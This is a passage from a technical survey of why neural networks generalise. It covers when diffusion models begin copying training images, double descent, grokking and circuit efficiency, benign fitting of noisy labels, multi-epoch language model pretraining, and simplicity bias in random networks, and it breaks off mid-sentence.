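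At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the share of copies. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower when the generated images are better. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copies of training images appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, or about 307,000 steps for a set of 1,024 faces. The network trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but by 1.62 million steps 47 per cent of its images were copies. At the same ratio, copying with 32,768 faces would start near 10 million steps, and the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million.

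The interval in which the model produces good, original images therefore grows with the size of the training set. It disappears below about 330 images, because copying starts after about 300 steps per image and the images take about 100,000 steps to reach their best quality. A network trained on 128 faces, for example, would start copying at around 38,000 steps.

The main results for the larger training sets leave open whether a network simply memorises each image after seeing it a fixed number of times. With batches of 512, a network sees each image about 154,000 times by the time copying starts, whatever the size of the set. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore also trained networks on the whole set at every step, so that after a given number of steps all the networks had seen each of their images equally often. Copying still started later for larger sets, in proportion to their size, so a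 fixed number of repetitions cannot explain when it starts.

This control covered only 128 to 512 faces, but Bonnaire and colleagues obtained the same result with up to 4,096 artificial data points drawn from two overlapping clouds in eight dimensions. The small example with private features suggests why repetition is not enough. Even if a network sees all n images at every step, each contributes only 1/n of the gradient.

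Bonnaire and colleagues compared U-Nets with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, each twice as wide as the one before. Doubling the width halved both the number of steps needed to produce good images and the number before the network began copying training images. By this rule, the widest network should produce good images after about 47,000 steps and start copying after about 150 steps per training image, though each step takes roughly four times as much computation as in the 4-million-parameter network. Because both times shrank together, the smallest training set for which early stopping worked hardly changed with width.

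The figure of 300 steps per image applies only to this set-up. On the artificial data, Bonnaire and colleagues also tried Adam, the usual optimiser for diffusion models, which adapts the step size for each weight. The network again started copying at a time proportional to the number of examples, but it took far fewer steps to produce both good samples and copies.

### The random-features explanation

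To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a two-layer network they could solve exactly. The first layer has fixed random weights and turns each input into p random features. Training adjusts only the second layer, so the loss is quadratic in the trained weights, as in least squares, and gradient descent again learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue.

Suppose there are n training points in d dimensions, with p much larger than n and n much larger than d. The eigenvalues then fall into distinct groups:

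- About d eigenvalues are large, of order p/d, and do not depend on n. Learning along these directions lowers the training loss and the test loss together.
- About n eigenvalues are much smaller and depend on the training set. Learning along these directions lowers the training loss but raises the test loss.
- The remaining directions affect neither loss.

In this model, the time to learn a direction is proportional to p/d divided by its eigenvalue. This time is constant for the large eigenvalues. When the noise is low, the smallest eigenvalues of the second group are roughly proportional to p/n, so the time to learn their directions is proportional to n/d. Doubling the number of training points therefore doubles the time to memorise them, but doesn't change the time to learn the general structure.

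Once n exceeds p, the network has too few parameters to memorise its training set, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a similar threshold for U-Nets. When n is below the threshold, the network can memorise its training set, and only the limit on training time prevents this.

The calculation is limited partly because its data come from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction, which leaves very little structure to learn. Also, p cancels out of both times, so the calculation explains why copying starts later with more data but not why wider U-Nets learn faster.

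### Larger networks, text and rules

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that the training time before copying begins is proportional to the size of the training set. They trained a network of about 500 million parameters on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR10 images. After 262,144 steps, copies made up about 1 per cent of the output for the largest set and all of it for small sets. With 16,384 images, a checkpoint saved when the training and validation losses separated produced no copies and had the best FID of the run, 5.4.

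Another experiment tested whether two networks learn the same thing before they start copying their training images. The networks were trained on two sets of 2,048 CelebA faces, with no image in common, and then generated images from the same initial noise. Early in training, they produced nearly identical faces. Later, when copying began, each network's faces drifted towards its own training set. The early faces can't have come from particular photographs, because the networks had none in common. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) turns this idea into a definition, under which a model generalises when its outputs reveal almost nothing about which of several independent datasets it was trained on.

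Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 165 million parameters to fill in missing characters in Wikipedia passages, using training sets of 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters each. The time at which the model began to reproduce the passages was again proportional to their number.

Most language models predict the next token rather than remove noise as diffusion models do. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) compared small models of both kinds on data that follow a rule. Some correct outputs match a training example by chance, so a model counted as memorising only when its share of matches was ten percentage points above the chance level. For both kinds, the training time to reach that point grew roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, with an exponent of 1.0 to 1.1. Larger models memorised sooner, and next-token models memorised sooner than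 diffusion models of similar size.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested these results on CIFAR10 with networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. More data again delayed memorisation. Larger networks memorised sooner, but they produced better images before that happened. Marion and Wu conclude that early stopping and the delay from large datasets largely explain why diffusion models in large-scale use do not memorise. They think the more pressing question is what the models learn before memorisation starts.

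Their results also show that the choice of validation measure matters. Measures of image quality such as FID gave almost the same value against the training images as against the test images, even as the model began to copy. These measures cannot detect copying because a set of copied photographs has realistic statistics. Quality also improved, worsened and then improved again within a single run, for reasons Marion and Wu could not identify, so someone who stopped at the first sign of worse images might have stopped too soon. The validation loss is a better warning of copying. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, it separated from the training loss some time before the first copies appeared.

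### Is the time to memorise always proportional to the data?

Favero and colleagues support the proportional rule with a calculation for kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide networks whose features barely change in training. They split the score of the training set into one part from the whole population of images and another from the particular images in the set. At low noise, the second part consists mainly of a small region around each training image in which the score points towards that image. The time to learn the population part does not depend on the number of training images, while the time to fit the small regions grows at least in proportion to that number.

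*The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) also finds that the interval for generalisation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n. It identifies a second group of memorising directions whose eigenvalues are inversely proportional to n², so doubling the data would quadruple the time needed to learn them. Memorisation could then start at a time proportional to n and finish at a time proportional to n².

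Farghly and colleagues calculate that, in a linear model, the test loss stays under control at low noise if training stops after a time of order 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise added to the images. The harmful directions take a time of order 1/σ⁴ to learn. For σ² = 0.01, these times are of order 100 and 10,000. The calculation keeps the ratio of dimensions to examples fixed, so it does not show how the time changes when only the dataset grows. In their experiments with U-Nets, the test loss had a single best stopping time, and the loss at that time did not increase as the networks grew.

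Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues find the largest departure from the proportional rule. They analyse kernel regression with about as many training images (n) as dimensions (d), and distinguish overfitting the loss from copying the images. The test loss is lowest at a training time proportional to d. The model starts to fit the small regions around individual images at a time proportional to n, as the proportional rule predicts. The training loss approaches zero at times that grow as a higher power of d, but the model then generates neither realistic new images nor copies. It begins to copy only at times that grow faster than any power of d.

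In this analysis, copying takes so long because an image being generated almost never comes close to a training image, so the small regions around training images have no effect on it. But in the experiments with U-Nets, copies appeared soon after the losses separated, at times proportional to the size of the dataset. The kernel model is probably a poor guide to copying in such networks. Until it starts to copy, the model can reproduce only the average and the correlations of its training data, which is far less than a U-Net learns about faces. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues say that overcoming this limit would require features that change during training, a more specialised architecture or data with simpler structure.

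The evidence supports the proportional rule for U-Nets on small images, up to tens of thousands of training images. Commercial models train on far larger collections, and nobody has trained one long enough to check the rule there. Marion and Wu suspect that for most practical datasets, memorisation would begin only after an unreasonable amount of training.

### Examples that early stopping protects badly

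Diffusion models can memorise some training examples earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) used unique training examples from an artificial grammar and recorded the training step at which each one first appeared in a model's output. The models first learned the grammar and produced valid new sequences. They then reproduced typical training examples, built from common elements, earlier than unusual ones. A stopping time that suits the average example may therefore be too late to prevent copies of the most typical ones.

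When the dataset is small, stopping early may also prevent the network from learning part of the rule. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a grammar with several levels, in which small units combine into larger ones. The model learned the lower levels first. With a moderate amount of data, it started to memorise before it had learned the higher levels, so there was no stopping time at which it knew the whole grammar and still produced original output. With more data, it learned the whole grammar before it started to memorise.

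Stopping early can also prevent a network from learning rare cases. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) explains that many datasets contain a large share of examples with features that occur only once, and that a network has to memorise these examples to predict them correctly. For instance, a photograph of a rare breed of dog may be the only one of its kind in the training set. In the example with private features, a rare but correct label and a wrong label both have an eigenvalue of 1/n, so gradient descent learns them at the same speed. If training stops early enough to avoid learning the wrong labels, the network won't learn the rare correct ones either.

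All of this assumes that the network learns the shared structure before it stores individual examples. Power and colleagues' networks memorised the examples from the modulo-97 table first, so stopping them as soon as they had fitted their training data would have prevented them from finding the rule.

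## When does training for longer give better generalisation?

Some networks improve on new cases long after they have fitted their training data. Stopping their training when the validation error first rises could produce a worse model than continuing.

### Double descent

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, gave a fifth of the CIFAR10 training photographs random wrong labels and trained image networks of many widths on them for up to 4,000 epochs (passes over the data). In networks too small to fit the training data, the test error fell throughout. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end, the error fell and then rose, so stopping early would have helped. In large networks, the error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues call this last pattern epoch-wise double descent. In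 some experiments with 10 per cent wrong labels, the test error was lower at the end than at the first minimum.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the effect of training time using effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number grows with training time. Suppose a network can fit 10,000 examples after 20 passes and 200,000 after 1,000 passes. If it trains on 50,000 examples, its effective complexity reaches 50,000 somewhere in between, and the test error should peak around that point. They conjecture that more training helps when the complexity is well below or well above the number of examples, and may hurt when the two are about equal. They cannot say in general how wide the harmful range is.

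Intuitively, a network that can only just fit the data has essentially one way to do so, and making it fit wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A network with spare capacity can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on its other predictions. Theory supports this explanation for linear models, but it remains an intuition for deep networks.

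*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains the curve differently, as the sum of two U-shaped error curves that reach their lowest points at different times. On this account, double descent does not require spare capacity, and the paper shows it in small networks too. In its example of a five-layer network trained with 20 per cent random labels, the test error fell twice, but it was still critical to stop training when that error was lowest.

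Double descent also occurs as the number of parameters grows. Wilson points out that linear models show it too and that the larger models in the second descent can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the data about equally well. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions its practical importance because researchers do not expect it when training includes early stopping, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

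### Grokking

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) describe epoch-wise double descent as delayed generalisation after overfitting. Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network answers the training questions almost perfectly long before it does better than chance on new ones.

In the most extreme example from Power and colleagues, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table's entries. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all the held-out entries right. The loss on held-out entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so ordinary early stopping would have kept a checkpoint from around step 100.

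The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues measured it on a table that shows how rearrangements of five objects combine. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point of data they removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so going from 30 to 25 per cent would make it five to eight times as long. With larger shares of a table, accuracy on the held-out entries rose almost together with training accuracy. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as with most of the other methods they tried.

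### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes after it has grokked. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113. It fitted the training entries quickly but generalised after about 10,000 passes through them.

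The network turns each number into an angle, like a position on a clock face. For a frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation by wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents the sines and cosines of wa and wb, then combines them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

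which is highest when c equals a + b, apart from multiples of 113. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113 because a full turn leads back to the same place.

A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one, so the network used five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. At frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.99. If the five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5. The network's performance dropped to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

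They could then follow this circuit, the part of the network that carries out the computation, through training. The network first memorised the training entries. Over the following passes, the rotation circuit grew gradually, but accuracy on held-out entries stayed low. Accuracy jumped only in a final stage, when weight decay removed the stored answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, noise from the stored answers had masked the rotation circuit.

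*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and similar periodic features in a diffusion model that learned modular addition from images. But according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention, the component that moves information between positions in a transformer, can learn algorithms that do not use trigonometric identities.

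### Why would training replace answers that already work?

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the fact that the loss can keep falling after every training answer is correct. It falls when the network becomes more confident, which requires larger logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The total is

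loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

where α sets the strength of the weight decay and the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce certain logits and the stored answers need 30. The penalties are then in the ratio 400 to 900, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the stored answers.

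This produces grokking only if the network also learns the general circuit more slowly than it stores the answers. In a small simulation with two ready-made circuits, Varma and colleagues made the general one the less efficient of the two, and the test loss never fell. When they made both circuits equally fast to learn, the test loss fell at once.

A memorising circuit needs a larger norm for each additional example it stores, while the general circuit's norm stays the same, so the general circuit is more efficient above some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues estimate that this size is somewhat below 1,500 examples for addition modulo 113. The similar comparison of bits for the modulo-97 table gave a much lower threshold of a few dozen examples.

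"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested this by taking a network that had learned the whole table and continuing to train it on only a small part. When that part was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, which the paper calls ungrokking. The threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. More training can therefore destroy a general solution as well as create one, even when all the labels are correct.

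Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on the held-out entries. Many others had intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully.

### Does grokking need weight decay?

Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, so the efficiency account cannot fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation in their own experiments. Varma and colleagues accept that grokking can happen without it, though more slowly, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. That would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker, but they did not test this suggestion.

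Other experiments show that the long delay depends on how training is set up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They argue that networks fit the training data at a wide range of weight norms but generalise only in a narrower one. A network that starts with very large weights can memorise the data at once, but its weights then take a long time to shrink into the range where it generalises. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and induced it on arithmetic data by adding inputs with misleading information.

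*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests the role of memorisation by changing the network's design. If networks are slow to generalise because they memorise first, making memorisation harder should shorten the delay. One change limits the sizes of the network's internal representations, and another makes it ignore the order of the two numbers it is given. The paper describes faster learning on addition and repeats the test on multiplication. However, building in the fact that a + b equals b + a gives the network part of the answer, so faster learning would not by itself show that memorisation caused the delay.

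A language model as a whole is less likely to show a sudden jump like the one in modular arithmetic. Varma and colleagues point out that their account requires two distinct groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. Predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Individual skills could still appear late without a visible jump in the average loss.

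### Cats, dogs and cars

Every label in these arithmetic tasks is correct, so a network can fit all of them without learning anything false. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, studied training with many random labels. Their training set contained 2,800 cat images and 2,800 dog images from CIFAR10, all correctly labelled, and 1,400 car images, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They measured the network's error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and tracked how many of the training cars it classified according to their random labels.

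They trained networks of several designs with about 1, 10 or 100 weights per training image, for 1,500 passes and without weight decay. In smaller or shallower networks, and in one whose image features stayed fixed at random values, error on new cats and dogs fell at first and rose later as the networks fitted the cars, which is the pattern early stopping assumes. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting the random labels of all 1,400 cars, and their test error hardly rose afterwards.

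A network might manage this by treating cars as a separate case, since no cars appear in the test. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on cats and dogs instead. About half of these labels were right by chance, so roughly a tenth of the training labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest test error after fitting all the random labels, although some then got noticeably worse. The test error stayed close to its best value in every design when training used random crops and flips, a different loss and a falling learning rate.

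This goes further than benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels exactly and still predicts well. A model can overfit benignly even if an earlier checkpoint predicted better, but here the best checkpoints came after the networks had fitted the wrong labels. The networks had not interpolated the data in the stricter sense of reaching zero training loss. Their loss was still falling slowly when training ended, so test error might have risen with further training.

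### How can storing random labels be harmless?

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduced this behaviour in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They used kernel regression, which predicts a label from how similar the new input is to each training input. A fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follows a linear rule, and the rest are coin tosses. When the inputs have many dimensions, the table of similarities between training inputs behaves, for this purpose, like

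K = μ₁²C + μ⋆²I

The matrix C contains the overlaps between training inputs, which let the model learn the rule. The identity matrix I adds extra similarity between each training input and itself. The model can use this extra similarity to store one example's label with almost no effect on new inputs, because a new input is almost never close enough to a training input to share it.

What matters is the ratio b = μ⋆²/μ₁², the strength of the private part relative to the shared part. After training to the end, the model keeps a fraction s/(s + b) of the fitted rule in a direction of strength s. Ridge regression has the same formula, with its penalty in place of b. The capacity to store single labels therefore acts like regularisation on the rule. If the private part is strong enough, the shared part does not have to bend to fit the coin tosses. The critical ratio is

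b_c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

or about 1.45 when 20 per cent of the labels are random, and it separates three regimes:

- If b is below b_c, the shared part fits too much of the noise. The test error falls and then rises, so stopping early helps.
- If b is above b_c, the test error falls until the end of training, but the model suppresses too much of the rule and ends with a higher error than at b_c.
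- If b equals b_c, the test error also falls until the end, and the final error is lower than any other kernel in the family achieves at any time.

In the kernel exp(−h(1 − u)), u measures the overlap between two inputs and h sets how quickly the similarity falls off. The kernel has b = 0.72 when h = 1 and b = 2.2 when h = 2. When 20 per cent of the labels are random, it needs early stopping at h = 1 but not at h = 2. Missing the best stopping time can make little difference. For one kernel, the mapped gains from stopping were between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

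For kernels below the critical ratio, a ridge penalty can make up the difference b_c − b and reach the same lowest error. Early stopping comes close to that error but never reaches it. The model can also produce a delay like grokking. When it started from large random values, it memorised the random labels before it finished learning the rule, even though its features never changed.

The theory does not explain how a deep network could arrive at a similar balance, because the theory uses a kernel fixed in advance and a linear rule, while the networks learn their features from the images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that the networks learn the same kind of geometry. In existing theories of shallow networks that do learn features, fitting noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse, so those theories do not explain the deep networks' behaviour either.

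### Repeated passes over the same text

For language models, the practical question is how often to reuse text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the compute used for training grows fourfold. To study a future shortage of text, they limited the training text to 200 million tokens but allowed any number of passes over it. Their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, whereas a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would suggest 10 million for this much text.

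With the usual weight decay of 0.1, repeating the text lowered the loss on new text at first, but too many passes raised it again. The model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than the one with 600 million, even when the number of passes was tuned for each size. In an earlier formula for the value of repeated text, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that more passes never hurt, but they fitted the formula without most of the runs that had overfitted.

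Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, the number of passes and the learning rate together:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. That gives about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Even with stronger weight decay, repeating the data helped only up to a point, and at the settings where the search ended, neither more nor fewer passes gave a better model.

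The best training time also depends on how the model will be used. Kim and colleagues built ensembles by training several models separately and averaging their outputs. The ensembles did best when each member was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model, even though this made each member overfit more. The researchers suggest that overfitted members may learn different aspects of the data. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter members was 3.27, below the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Both figures extrapolate from small numbers of runs, but an ensemble of three members, with the settings tuned for a single model, had a loss below 3.43.

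When compute is also limited, training every ensemble member to its best point may waste some of it. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) calculates how to divide a fixed amount of compute between training for longer and training more members. In its model, it is best to stop training while the ensemble's test loss is still falling and use the remaining compute to train more members.

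### What decides whether to continue?

More training can help only if the network still has something useful to learn. Stephenson (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, built a solvable model in which some informative features are slow to learn. Removing those features from the input eliminated double descent but made generalisation worse. Changing the training to remove the rise in error gave results at least as good as ordinary training. In this model, double descent occurred only above a certain level of noise, and early stopping remained effective above a second, higher level.

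Learning useful structure late in training improves generalisation only if the network keeps that structure, which depends on the amount of data and the regularisation. In modular arithmetic, weight decay favours the general circuit when the dataset is above the critical size and memorised answers when it is below. When labels are wrong, generalisation also depends on whether the network can memorise them without changing its predictions on other inputs. Larger and deeper image networks seem to do this better than small ones.

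The validation error does not indicate in advance whether these conditions hold. A rise can be the start of lasting overfitting or the middle of a double descent, and a plateau can last for millions of passes before a network generalises. If compute is available, the safer course is to keep the best checkpoint and continue training. If the later checkpoints are worse, the earlier model is still available and only the extra computation is wasted.

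## Do neural networks favour simple functions without being told to?

Zhang and colleagues' image network generalised well without weight decay or random cropping, so explicit regularisation cannot be the main reason it generalised. Many researchers credit a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions among those that fit the data. In common network designs, part of this bias exists before training starts, because random weights tend to produce simple functions.

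### Drawing weights at random

The parameter-function map maps each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

A single artificial neuron with two yes-or-no inputs shows how this happens. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b uniformly at random from −1 to 1, the neuron outputs 0 for every input 27 per cent of the time, but computes "x₁ and x₂" only 2 per cent of the time. It always outputs 0 if b is negative and the weights are too small to outweigh it, even together. To compute "and", the two weights must outweigh a negative b together but not separately, which few settings achieve.

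In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured the effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The neurons used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

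They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights. Some functions came up repeatedly, although the chance of any function appearing twice would be less than one in 10¹⁸ if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for roughly 1 per cent of all draws. If this pattern holds for every possible function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although no sample could include the rarest functions.

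To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string is mostly repeated patterns. All the frequent functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

Coding theory explains part of this. Anyone who knows the parameter-function map can give frequent functions short codewords, and the map itself takes little space to describe. A frequent function must therefore have a short description. The corresponding bound is

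P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound does not prove that a particular map is biased. It shows only that if some functions are much more frequent than others, the frequent ones are simple.

The probability of fitting the data by chance also gives a guarantee like the Occam bound. Suppose that random weights fit all m training examples with probability P, and that a learner keeps drawing weights until they fit. With probability at least 1 − d,

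−ln(1 − average error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/d)) / (m − 1)

With 64 examples and d = 0.01, a P of one in a thousand limits the average error to 23 per cent. If P is only 2⁻⁶⁴, as for coin tosses, the limit is 57 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent error expected from guessing. To apply the result to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent samples almost evenly from the weights that fit the examples.

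### Weakening the bias

A strong bias towards simple functions in random networks may not be why trained networks generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is by varying the strength of the bias. They replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1. As the spread σ of the random initial weights increases, deep tanh networks go from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias weakens as this happens. In ReLU networks, σ hardly affects the bias.

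In one experiment, ten-layer networks were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. On simple target functions, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Even the networks with σ = 8 had a strong bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that they produce the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. This bias is still too weak to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If the probability of each function falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. The networks with σ = 1 came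 close to this balance. If the probability fell only like 2^(−0.9K), random weights would produce functions of complexity 120 about 1,000 times as often as functions of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues then predicted how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be:

P(K after training) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ

P(K) is the probability that random weights produce a function of complexity K. The other factor is the chance that a function with error ε(K) fits all m training examples, where ε(K) comes from the five most accurate functions of that complexity. The formula uses no information about gradient descent, but it captured the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent from 1,000 starting points, for three target functions, several sizes of training set and both values of σ. This agreement is better evidence than the difference in test error, because larger initial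 weights can also change how gradient descent proceeds.

Another experiment rejected every solution above a set complexity limit. The error of the learner that picked at random grew in proportion to the limit once the limit exceeded the target's complexity. For networks with σ = 1, raising the limit made little difference, because they rarely found the more complex functions. A built-in bias towards simple functions can therefore have much the same effect as a limit on description length.

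On handwritten digits and CIFAR10 photographs, test error also rose with both σ and depth. The prediction formula can't be applied to problems this large, so these results show only a similar pattern.

### Network design or gradient descent?

*Neural Redshift* (2024) traces the bias towards simple functions in random networks to common components of their design: ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers passing between layers). ReLU networks kept this bias at any depth and with weights of any size, while other designs could weaken or avoid it.

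Gradient descent may add a bias of its own. Researchers test this by comparing it with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. The volume hypothesis is that weight settings that generalise well take up far more volume in weight space than those that fit equally well but generalise badly. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are so common. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes versions of the hypothesis in which volume is the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces.

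Early experiments found that guessing weights and gradient descent gave similar accuracy, but Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute the similarity to poorly chosen starting weights for gradient descent. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The guessed networks averaged 82.8 per cent accuracy on test images. Gradient descent reached 83.6 per cent from the starting weights of the earlier experiments and 96.3 per cent from standard ones. The earlier weights were so large that as soon as a network classified the training images correctly, it assigned very high probabilities to the correct answers, which made the loss tiny and almost stopped training.

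Guess and check works only with very small training sets. Random guesses match 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,536 attempts, but matching 600 labels from ten classes would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this limit with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The more often it has visited a combination, the less likely it is to return, so it eventually reaches the extremely rare settings that fit every example.

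They applied the algorithm to networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The table gives test accuracy for their smallest network on images of digits and clothing. All the random networks fit the training set.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
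| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap generally narrowed as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this explains why experiments with few examples had contradicted the volume hypothesis while experiments with many had supported it. But the ratio of error rates did not always shrink. On digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by gradient descent when both had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

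The results also disagree about the effect of network size. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped gradient descent but not guess and check, and that extra depth hurt both. Pakman and colleagues found that wider random networks generally did better and that depth had mixed effects. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove for simple settings that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. Volume alone therefore seems to explain more for some networks and data than for others.

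Random networks that fit their training data did much better than chance in these experiments, so network design accounts for a good part of generalisation. Gradient descent clearly improves generalisation further, at least when data are scarce. Mingard and colleagues similarly use the built-in bias to explain why large networks generalise at all, and allow that training methods may explain why some generalise better than others.

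### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay is another possible source of simplicity bias. Random networks favour simple functions even without it, but Varma and colleagues' account of grokking suggests that it can determine which of two solutions persists. Musat proves a general connection between small weights and short programs.

His theorem concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can extend their working memory as they go. This allows them to run any program. Every weight is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. For a function f, let N be the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by δ², among networks that compute f. Then

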